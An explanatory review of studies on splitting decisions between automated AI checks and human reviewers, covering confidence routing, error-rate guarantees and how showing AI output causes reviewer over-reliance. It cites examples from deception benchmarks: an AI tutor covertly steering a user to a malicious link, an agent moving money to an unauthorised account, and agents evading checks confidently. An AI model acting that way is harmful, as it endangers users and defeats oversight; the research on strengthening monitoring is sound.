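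| Difference Awareness | 48.3% | 37.9% | 48.3% | 65.5% |

The best method on each dataset beat the better single source by between 0 and 3.8 points. The best method varied by dataset, and choosing it after seeing the results overstates the gain, because some of it may be luck. Some of the methods had mostly learned which source was better on a whole dataset, which an organisation could learn from a table of average accuracies. For example, the confidence estimator sent 96% of the SafeAgentBench tasks to people.

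### Why fact-checking went better

Routing gained 1.6 points on the Gemini sentences, so the contrast with the one-point gain over all of Shi and colleagues' items is smaller than it first appears. Part of the contrast may come from stricter testing, since both 2026 studies fitted their cut-offs on items separate from the ones used for testing.

The fact-checking score was also better suited to routing because it was finely graded, with about 33 usable runs per sentence. Agreement among Shi and colleagues' five runs can take only a few values, and many items tie at the highest value.

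But the largest difference may be in how accurate people were on the uncertain cases. On the fact-checking sentences below the cut-off, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the check. On 122 of the test items where Xu and colleagues' model was least confident, people were right 35.2% of the time and the model 37.7%. These items were hard for both, so sending them all to people would not have improved accuracy. Their errors still differed enough for an oracle router, which picks the correct answer whenever either has it, to reach 53.3%, but the model's low confidence didn't show which of the two to follow.

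Whether people do better than the model on uncertain cases varies by task, even with the same model. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. On CulturalBench, people alone were right on 33 of these items and Sonnet alone on 17. On the BBEH-Safety puzzles, people alone were right on 11 and Sonnet alone on 17.

This is a problem for any rule that has to serve many tasks. Jain and colleagues needed one cut-off for one task. Shi and colleagues fitted their cut-offs on pooled items from six datasets and then applied them to eight, two of which had supplied no training items. Xu and colleagues fitted separate cut-offs for groups of datasets, but had only 634 items to fit them on. An organisation that routes a single, stable type of case is closer to the situation in the fact-checking study and may reasonably hope for a similar result.

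### Confidently wrong verdicts

A confidence threshold never sends a person the errors the check makes with high confidence. Even on the Gemini sentences, where routing worked, about 125 of the check's roughly 236 errors were above the cut-off, so more than half would never have reached a reviewer.

The loss was larger in Shi and colleagues' safety tasks. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The people correctly refused to let the robot proceed, but the rule that compared levels of agreement broke ties in the AI's favour and kept Sonnet's answer. No cut-off on agreement can separate these tasks from the ones on which Sonnet is unanimous and right, so a cut-off that sent these tasks for review would send every other task too.

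Changing the signal often didn't help either. On SafeAgentBench, Liars' Bench and SHADE-Arena, the agreement rule and two versions of the content-based router all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that people could have made. On the other five datasets, that share was only 3% or 4%. The problem is probably worse when an AI agent is trying to deceive the check, because if the agent succeeds, the check passes its output with high confidence.

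Some evidence suggests that better signals are possible. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen gave five identical answers on 62% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts, and agreement had an AUROC of only 0.56 there. The trained estimator, which reads the model's reasoning, reached 0.67. Predicting whether one answer was right from the correctness of the other four gave an AUROC of 0.90. Nobody could use that method in practice because it needs the reference labels, but it shows that Qwen's errors are concentrated in particular transcripts. A signal that recognised those transcripts could find errors that repeated sampling misses.

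Routing by content can in principle catch confident errors because it ignores confidence. With Sonnet, the content-based router caught 191 human corrections that the agreement rule missed, and missed 26 that the agreement rule caught. But it replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones. With GPT-5.4-mini giving the AI answers, the router was 4.6 points more accurate than the AI alone on Liars' Bench and 6.9 points less accurate on CulturalBench. It was also unstable. When the researchers added worked examples to its instructions, it changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles, describing them as mechanical work in one version and formal reasoning in the other.

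### Letting people mark where to trust the check

Another approach is to have people decide in advance which kinds of cases to trust the software on. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested this on content moderation, with a much simpler model than today's. They recruited 240 crowdworkers to write rules, each consisting of a single keyword. The system reported a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the model had classified it as toxic. To choose keywords, participants searched for a word and saw how the model had labelled the comments containing it, but not the correct labels. A comparison group wrote conventional rules, which report every comment that contains the keyword.

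The model was trained on Wikipedia comments. Half the participants worked with Wikipedia comments and half with Reddit comments, on which the model was much less accurate. In both settings, the participants' rules had higher precision (the share of reported comments that were actually toxic) than the model alone. On Wikipedia, they also beat the conventional rules. The keyword "you" is useless by itself, but it worked well in combination with the model, which was good at telling whether a comment containing it was a personal attack.

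On Reddit, delegation did no better than conventional rules. Participants who saw a list of the words that most influenced the model did worse, perhaps because the list drew them towards a common swear word that Reddit users often write harmlessly. The model was weakest on Reddit, and people also found it harder to mark out reliable regions there. A confidence threshold would not have helped either, since only 58% of the comments the model rated at least 93% likely to be toxic were toxic.

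Lai and colleagues did not count the toxic comments that fell outside every rule, because moderators usually ignore them. In a system for reviewing AI outputs, such cases would go to people, and the study doesn't show how accurate the whole system would be.

The idea might still suit today's checks, which behave in ways that people can describe. On CulturalBench, Sonnet's answers were much less reliable when it marked more than one option as true. If people had decided all of those questions, Shi and colleagues' counts imply that accuracy would have risen by about 6 points, four times the best gain from using confidence. But the researchers found that pattern by reading the test results, and nobody has tried the rule on new questions.

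### Thresholds with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied selective classification, which starts from a tolerable error rate, to language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The user picks a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerated chance that the procedure fails, δ. The method finds a cut-off λ such that

P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

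holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It works as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred cases with human verdicts. The main experiments used 500.
2. Start with a very strict cut-off, such as 0.999, and count how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. Work out an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, allowing for luck in the sample.
4. Lower the cut-off in steps, and stop before the bound exceeds α.

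Suppose α and δ are both 10%. With 10 disagreements in 200 cases, the observed rate is 5% and the bound is about 7.6%, so the cut-off can go lower. At the next step there are 27 disagreements in 300 cases. The observed rate of 9% is still below 10%, but the bound is about 11.5%, so the method keeps the stricter cut-off.

This caution makes the method meet its target much more often. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials and accepted 55.7% of the cases. Choosing a cut-off for GPT-4 from the observed rate alone accepted about as many cases but met the target in only 47.5% of trials. Treating GPT-4's confidence as the true probability of agreement, and so accepting every verdict above 0.9, met it in 42.0%.

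To save money, Jung and colleagues tried a small model first and passed uncertain cases to a larger one, and then to GPT-4. If GPT-4 was uncertain too, the system gave no verdict. It didn't send those cases to people, but an organisation could. For the summaries, people would then have to review 44% of them. The guarantee covers only the verdicts the system gives, so it doesn't show that people would do better on the rest. In another experiment, on chatbot replies, people agreed with each other less often on the cases without a verdict (81.5%) than on the others (90.2%), so reviewers may be less reliable on the cases that reach them.

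The software can keep more cases when its confidence better separates right verdicts from wrong ones. GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55. Jung and colleagues raised the AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.76 by showing the model a few of one person's past choices before asking for a verdict, repeating this with examples from other people, and averaging the results. On one of the two datasets, examples with random labels worked almost as well, so much of the benefit there may have come from varying the prompt.

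If a check's confidence doesn't predict whether it is right, the method sends nearly every case to a person. For example, such a check that is right on 59% of transcripts cannot reach 90% accuracy at any cut-off. Reviewing so many cases is expensive, but better than accepting the verdicts without knowing how many are wrong.

The guarantee also limits only the average error among accepted verdicts. The remaining errors are all confident, and they may all be of the same dangerous kind. When harm is rare, even a check that passes everything easily meets a 90% target. An organisation would therefore need a separate limit on the share of harmful actions that the check passes, and enough harmful examples to set it.

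Several papers from 2026 extend the approach. *SCOPE* judges each pair of texts in both orders and combines the results into one uncertainty score. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* combines several AI judges while keeping a guarantee. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* evaluates uncertain cases a second way before abstaining. Its method accepted more cases than a single-stage method, and the observed error stayed within the target in every test, but the paper leaves subjective judgements to future work. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, then names a single winner only if it can certify the choice. A reviewer given the shortlist would have fewer options to compare.

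These guarantees generally assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues set their cut-offs on replies from some chatbots and tested them on replies from others, and still met the target in more than 90% of trials. Changes over time may be harder to handle. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising a cut-off never lowers the accuracy of the accepted verdicts if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the verdicts above it. For example, if verdicts with 70% to 80% confidence are right 90% of the time and those above 80% are right only 85% of the time, raising the cut-off from 70% to 80% lowers accuracy.

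An organisation can look for such reversals in labelled cases that it did not use to set the cut-off. Doku counted reversals in film-rating data where tastes had changed over time. There were three when confidence depended on the number of past ratings, as many as when the system abstained at random. Signals based on disagreement between models or on how recent the data were reduced the number to one or two.

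## What happens when reviewers see the check's answer

Once a router has sent a case to a reviewer, someone has to decide how much of the AI's work the reviewer sees. People usually perform better with AI than without it, but people and AI working together often perform worse than the better of the two would alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations of a person and an AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them brought gains when people outperformed the AI and losses when the AI outperformed people. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, combinations did better on tasks that involve creating content, but this is of limited use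 here because reviewers judge existing content.

A later synthesis from the same group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion with more data. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of those results included a test of the AI alone, and on these the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A study that never tests the AI alone can therefore easily mislead, because the AI may look like a useful assistant when it would have done better without the person. The margin of error for this shortfall overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so the two don't show that combinations are getting worse.

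Results varied greatly between experiments, so these averages can't predict how a particular review process will perform. The pattern behind the 2024 average is more useful because it suggests assisting people on cases where they still beat the check, which are the cases a good router sends them.

### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

An overall accuracy figure can hide what assistance does to reviewers. Shi and colleagues therefore split it in two:

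q₁ = the share of cases people get right when the AI is right,

q₀ = the share of cases people get right when the AI is wrong.

If the AI is right on a share a of the cases, then

human accuracy = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀.

The second term, (1 − a) × q₀, is the share of cases where the AI is wrong and the reviewer is right, so it is where a reviewer can improve on the AI's accuracy. Someone who copied every AI verdict would have a q₁ of 100% and a q₀ of zero, so they would be as accurate as the AI and never correct it.

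Suppose a check is right 80% of the time. Reviewers working alone judge 80% of the cases the check gets right correctly, and half of the cases it gets wrong, so their accuracy is 74%. After the organisation starts showing them the check's verdict, those figures change to 95% and 20%, and their accuracy rises to 80%. The reviewers are now no more accurate than the check, and out of every 100 cases they catch four of its errors, down from ten. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would call the change a success and miss the drop in errors caught.

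Which number matters depends on how the organisation uses the verdicts. If the reviewer's decision is final, accuracy across all reviewed cases matters, and a gain in q₁ can make up for a loss in q₀. If the reviewer's job is to catch what the check missed, q₀ matters most, especially when a missed harm is far worse than a false alarm.

### Ten groups of fact-checkers

The most detailed test of what to show reviewers comes from Jain and colleagues, who used the 280 Gemini sentences on which their check was least confident. They divided a pool of raters into ten groups with no overlap, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help. Eight saw different parts of the check's output, which could include:

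- search results from the web;
- evidence, meaning verbatim quotes that the AI had selected from those results;
- reasoning about each claim in the sentence;
- verdicts on the claims and the sentence;
- a confidence score.

The last group saw a debate, in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not.

The check was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so always following it would have lowered accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy of individual reviewers. The 45% figure is calculated from the rest of its row.

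| What reviewers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI material | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a small overall gain that could be due to chance. Reviewers over-relied on the AI even though the interface warned them several times that the material could be misleading. A verdict with a confidence score but no evidence also caused over-reliance. With a verdict alone, accuracy dropped slightly, but that could be due to chance.

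Showing reviewers the AI's evidence without its verdict was the only form of assistance that clearly helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. One plausible reason is that the AI can find the right web page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a reviewer who sees only the page can draw a better one.

The debate and the bare search results neither helped nor hurt much, and reviewers may have ignored them. The debate group had twice as much text to read as any other group, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

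The case for showing evidence is good but not overwhelming. The overall gain had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers tested nine forms of assistance. If none had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this extreme. The evidence group did significantly better than only two of the other eight assisted groups.

The best choice also depends on how often the AI is right on the cases people review. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, showing the reasoning and verdicts would produce more accurate reviews than showing only evidence once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the reviewed sentences. At about that point, though, the AI alone would be as accurate as either group of reviewers, so there would be little reason for people to review the sentences. An organisation that tested its assistant on all its cases might well choose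 the version with verdicts, then find that it did badly on the uncertain cases that reached reviewers.

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence experiment with 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Replacing the check's verdicts on these sentences with the majority's raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 91.3%. Using the original unassisted reviewers' verdicts instead gave 89.3%. However, people from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the two-point improvement over unassisted review may have come from practice.

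### Practice and pay

The later round, with more practised raters, suggests practice explains much of it. Unassisted individuals were right on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Routing to the majority vote gave overall accuracy of 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it.

Seeing the check's full output with its confidence score lowered these more practised reviewers' individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Unassisted reviewers were 13.6 percentage points more accurate than the check on those sentences, while reviewers who saw everything were 9.5 points more accurate, so the assistance removed about 30% of the accuracy gained from a review. When the researchers left out the confidence score, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance. Varying the type of assistance according to the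 check's confidence didn't raise accuracy either.

It makes sense that skilled reviewers would gain less, since they can find good evidence themselves and would lose more accuracy by following a check that is right only 60% of the time. But the study did not isolate the effect of practice. Some participants had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks in the meantime, and weaker reviewers may have left the pool. Even so, an organisation that tests an assistant on new recruits shouldn't assume the result will hold six months later.

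Paying reviewers for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among unassisted reviewers, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, a borderline significant result. But among reviewers offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than those without assistance. Lack of effort is apparently not the only cause of over-reliance.

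### Suggested answers

Showing reviewers several possible answers might be safer than showing one verdict, because it reminds them that the AI could be wrong. Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 122 test items where the model had little confidence. Reviewers saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

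Most of the gain came from items the model got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the model got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, and 61% of responses to those items did adopt the AI's suggestion. But people were no less accurate on those items than they had been without help, so the average did not show over-reliance in the stricter sense of suggestions making people less accurate. With majority votes instead of individual answers, none of the differences were statistically significant.

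The researchers read through the items and found that suggestions helped when they were easy to check. In a long story, a suggested answer gave people something specific to look for. Suggestions did more harm on tedious problems such as deeply nested logical expressions, which careful people could solve alone but where an AI answer offered a shortcut. For some transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour, a suggestion that something was wrong led people to look again at conduct they would otherwise have dismissed as harmless.

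Shi and colleagues also tested a version designed to reduce deference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and reviewers couldn't see its ranking or confidence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, the accuracy of three-person committees fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

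Hiding the ranking didn't make people good at spotting the right alternative. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of reviewers who picked an answer from the list chose the right one on Liars' Bench, and 16% on Attune. A persuasive rationale may be enough to steer people even when they don't know which answer the model prefers.

The worst result was on FACTS, where committee accuracy fell by 26.3 points. The assistant could not search the web there, although the version of Sonnet that answered the questions by itself could. So people were choosing from a list written by a weaker system, and they may have searched less themselves. This result is better evidence about giving reviewers a poorly equipped assistant than about suggested answers in general.

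These comparisons were also not randomised. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study, using different people for each condition within a dataset, and have no record of random assignment. On SafeAgentBench, for example, 11 people worked without help and 21 with suggested answers. Some of the differences between conditions may reflect who took part. Still, the same pattern appeared with a second form of assistance and a different model, and it resembles what Jain and colleagues found when they showed reviewers the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

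### Splitting a task into parts

A different approach is to divide a question into smaller ones and ask people only about the parts that are difficult for the AI. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini wrote the subtasks, answered each one and flagged those where its confidence was below 80%. People answered the flagged subtasks, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. It produced an average of about nine subtasks per item and sent fewer than two of them to people.

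This reduced majority-vote accuracy over the 122 items from 35.2% to 29.5%. The method helped most on questions that break down into separate steps, though the samples were tiny. On factual questions that chain several lookups together, correct answers rose from 9 to 11 out of 20. On questions about long stories, they rose from 6 to 10 out of 16, but the model answered nearly all those subtasks itself, and the final score was the same as the model's own. On graduate-level science questions, which require combining several pieces of expert knowledge, correct answers fell from 6 to 1 out of 12.

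On the three deception datasets, all 17 answers were wrong. Unassisted committees had been right on 9 of the 17 and the model alone on 14. The question was whether the AI assistant in a transcript had behaved suspiciously, but the model split the topic of the conversation into subtasks instead. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The model was confident about all 14, so none went to a person, and nobody was asked whether the behaviour was suspicious.

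Shi and colleagues changed the method to require the model to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask related to it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Reviewers could edit those answers and also check the final answer. The collapse on deception did not recur. On the SHADE-Arena transcripts, committees using this method were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 60% for unassisted committees. But Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, so the assisted committees did no better than the model.

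The new version raised committee accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5% across all 3,957 items, but accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions Gemini got wrong. Reviewers may have had too little left to do. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so most reviewers were checking finished work.

Seeing a model's subtasks can also mislead reviewers when its final answer is correct. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer and 60 years after a certain Danish producer. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the three assisted reviewers saw only its steps. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director. One of the three unassisted reviewers found the right answer after almost ten minutes.

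### How assistance can cancel the benefit of routing

Assistance from the check can make people's mistakes more like the check's, which reduces the potential benefit of routing. The table compares unassisted and assisted committees in Shi and colleagues' study. The assisted figures for opportunity and for the oracle router are calculated from the published accuracies.

| | Sonnet: no help | Sonnet: suggested answers | Gemini: no help | Gemini: subtasks |
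|---|---|---|---|---|
| People right when the model is right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| People right when the model is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| People right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Oracle router | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

With Gemini, people became two points more accurate, but the best result any router could achieve fell by about five points. The most that routing could add to the better single source fell from 13.2 points to 6.9 with Gemini, and from 12.7 to 7.1 with Sonnet.

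A real router captures only part of the possible gain, so the practical loss is smaller. Shi and colleagues measured it with a router that chose the more confident answer, whether from the model or an individual reviewer. The router took the model's answer on 60% to 70% of items, so better human answers where the model was right added little. But where the model was wrong, the routed answers were 7.2 points less accurate when reviewers saw suggested answers than when they worked unassisted. With subtasks, the routed answers were 1.7 points less accurate than with unassisted reviewers, a difference that could be chance.

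Assistance can distort the signals the router uses as well as the reviewer's verdict. Reviewers who worked with subtasks reported higher confidence, so the router chose their answers more often. The combined result was 0.5 points less accurate than with unassisted reviewers, although the margin of error includes a small gain.

The insider-trading report described earlier, which unassisted reviewers judged correctly and Sonnet did not, shows how this can happen in a single case. Sonnet's confidence was low enough that a threshold rule would have sent the report to people. But all three reviewers who saw Sonnet's suggested answers also called it deceptive, and their average confidence was only 42%, compared with 67% for the unassisted group. The router would have done its job, and the assistance would have undone it. (Shi and colleagues picked this case because the reviewers switched, so it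 doesn't show how often this happens.)

Seeing a suggested answer can make reviewers less accurate in the cases where mistakes are most serious. On SafeAgentBench tasks that gave a household robot detailed unsafe plans, unassisted committees approved 10.3% of the plans. They approved 18.8% with suggested answers and about 15% with subtasks. Both methods also made people less likely to refuse safe plans, so an average over safe and unsafe plans would hide part of the harm.

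### Designs with some support

Showing evidence without a verdict has the best direct support of any design in these studies. It made less practised reviewers more accurate on the cases a router had sent them, without making them worse where the check was wrong, but the benefit disappeared in the later round. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which showing retrieved sources also avoided over-reliance. Both findings concern factual claims that people can look up. For a long agent transcript, the equivalent might be to highlight the actions that matter without calling them suspicious. Xu and colleagues propose something close to this for deception, but have not tested it. The AI would also have to judge which passages to highlight, so an AI that missed an attack could direct the reviewer's attention away from it.

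Asking reviewers for their own verdict before showing them anything has less direct support. Jain and colleagues cite experiments on other kinds of decision in which committing to an answer first reduced over-reliance. Shi and colleagues call this promising but say it still needs testing on AI oversight, particularly on cases where the model is confidently wrong. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* offers some indirect evidence. It describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems for more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Combining the two gave more accurate diagnoses than either people or AI alone, because they made different errors. That supports keeping human judgements separate from the AI's, but it doesn't show what happens when people see the AI's answer and may revise their own.

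Recording a reviewer's first verdict is useful even if it does not reduce over-reliance. The organisation can compare it with the final verdict and, once it has reference labels, count how often the AI's material corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. It can also give the router the first verdict, which the AI has not yet influenced. Recording this verdict adds time to each case, and extra time does not guarantee quality. Every form of assistance that Jain and colleagues tried slowed reviewers down, and in Shi and colleagues' data, large increases in time often brought no gain in accuracy.

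## How the best division changes as checks improve

When a company replaces its automated check with a better one, the new check gets some cases right that used to need a person, so the old division of work may waste reviewers' time or lower accuracy. But running an experiment with reviewers for every new model would be slow and expensive. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) propose measuring once how accurate people are when they see an AI's estimates, then using that measurement to work out the best division for other checks. In August 2026 they revised the paper and applied the method to a newer model.

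### A curve for human accuracy

The method is for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that the statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the share of statements with a given x that people get right when they see x and make the final decision. The rule is then

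automate if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise give the case to a person.

The values of V below are estimates from the first stage of the researchers' experiment.

| AI's probability of "true" (x) | AI right | People right, V(x) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | person |
| 65% | 65% | 67% | person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

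People did better than the AI when x was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range.

Someone who sees an estimate of 81% might ignore it, skip a web search because of it, or give it too much or too little weight. Telling these reactions apart would require a model of how people think. V(x) doesn't need one because it measures only how often the final verdict is right, so it includes the effects of mistaken beliefs and reduced effort. It also shows when people use the AI badly. Copying the AI on these statements gives 81% accuracy, so an accuracy of 79% means people would have done better to copy it.

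The shape of V determines how much to tell reviewers. V is convex if a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. In that case, giving people a less precise version of the AI's estimate never raises their average accuracy, so the organisation should show the exact figure on every case it sends to a person. For example, suppose half the cases have an x of 24% and half have 81%. People average 76% accuracy if they see the exact figures, but the curve implies an accuracy of about 63% if they see only the overall average of about 53%.

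V might not be convex if people stop trying when the AI seems sure. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. According to an account Collins quotes, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. A vaguer estimate could then lead to better decisions.

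The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Someone who sees "70%" must be equally accurate whether every such statement has a 70% chance of being true or half have 50% and half have 90%. People can be biased or lazy without breaking this assumption, as long as they react in the same way to the same number. The assumption fails if people and the AI find the same cases easy, because a group of statements that averages 70% might then include many that people would have got right anyway.

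### Testing the predictions

Agarwal and colleagues used 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia, 65.4% of them true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access. The researchers recalibrated the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false" against the labels. The participants were lay people from Prolific who could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

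In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but people and the AI did well on different statements. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) estimated V from these answers and found no evidence against convexity. The researchers then used V to predict the accuracy of five policies and registered the predictions before the second stage. In September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy.

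| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | AI's exact estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | no estimate for the statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | AI's exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | one of three AI estimates (low, middling or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | no estimate for the statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

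Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The third prediction was the easiest because it repeated the policy from the first stage. The largest error was for people working without AI estimates, who did better than predicted. Statements on which the AI was confident were probably a little easier for people too, which mildly violates the method's assumption.

Selective automation beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, the same gain that Jain and colleagues got from routing the Gemini sentences. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The AI was unsure about all of these statements, and V is fairly flat in that range, so learning that the estimate was 45% or 60% gave people little useful information. Withholding the estimate also saved time. Averaged over all statements, including the automated ones, people spent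 about 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the AI's estimate, 20 seconds with selective automation and assistance, and 16 seconds with selective automation and no assistance.

Other kinds of assistance may still help. The participants saw only a probability, while the reviewers who benefited from assistance in Jain and colleagues' first test saw evidence. The estimates were also useful when people had to decide every case, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. An organisation that must have a person decide every case therefore has more reason to show the AI's estimate than one that can automate the easy cases.

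Routing can change how people judge the cases they receive. Suppose the AI automatically accepts every statement with an x above 58% and people judge the rest. A method that treats people's skill as fixed would predict 61.2% accuracy on those cases, based on how unassisted people did on them within the full mixture. V predicts 65.3%, because people who know that fewer of the remaining statements are true can adjust their judgements. Nobody tested this policy, but it illustrates a weakness of choosing a cut-off from verdicts people gave before any routing.

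### Too much faith in their own judgement

The participants gave the AI's confident estimates too little weight. Their answers suggest that they trusted themselves too much, rather than that they distrusted the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false.

To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues compared people's answers with and without AI estimates and modelled how people combined the AI's information with their own. They estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in themselves would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Unlike the estimate of V, this calculation depends on a model of how people reason, which assumes, for example, that everyone combines the two sources in the same way.

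One way to make people take more notice of the AI's estimates is to exaggerate them. The researchers calculated that this would raise accuracy from 73.5% to 74.7% if people kept responding as though the estimates were unaltered. But if people learned to discount the exaggeration, accuracy would fall to 73.3%.

Participants also worked less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. The estimated loss of accuracy was small, however. The accuracy of people's own information fell by 2.7 points on statements the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true, and did not clearly fall on the others.

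### Replacing GPT-4o with a 2026 model

If V describes the people and not the AI, a better check changes how many cases fall between the 33% and 69% cut-offs but doesn't move the cut-offs. Agarwal and colleagues used this to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They gave Sol web access, had it assess 5,000 of the statements, and combined its estimates with the human curve from 2024.

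| | GPT-4o, no web access | GPT-5.6 Sol, web access |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division, with the AI's estimate shown | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still receive about one case in seven, but the gain over full automation would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. Most of those cases would be close to a cut-off, where people are only slightly more accurate than the AI. Adding one correct verdict takes about 20 reviews with GPT-4o and would take about 35 with Sol.

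Having people decide everything raises accuracy by 0.8 points over full automation when the check is GPT-4o, but would lower it by 3.4 points with Sol. A company that kept this policy while upgrading from GPT-4o to Sol would still see accuracy rise from 74.1% to 83.0%, so it might not notice that Sol would do better alone.

These figures are predictions, since nobody has repeated the experiment with people who see Sol's estimates. The remaining gain of 0.4 points may well be too high. GPT-4o couldn't search the web but the participants could, and they reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements in the first stage. Some of their advantage probably came from looking up facts that GPT-4o lacked. Sol can look up the same facts, so the statements for which its estimates are still uncertain may be ones that a quick search doesn't settle. On those statements, people might do worse than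 the 62% accuracy they achieved when GPT-4o's estimate was 50%.

Errors in the labels add to the uncertainty. The researchers examined 20 of the statements on which Sol disagreed with the label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share held for all its apparent errors, Sol's real error rate would be around 5% instead of 13.6%, though a sample of 20 is too small to give a precise estimate. The results may also understate how useful Sol could be, because the researchers had to ask it to state a probability, and its answers often looked rounded. GPT-4o was right only 67.5% of the time when asked this way, compared with 73.3% when they used its word probabilities.

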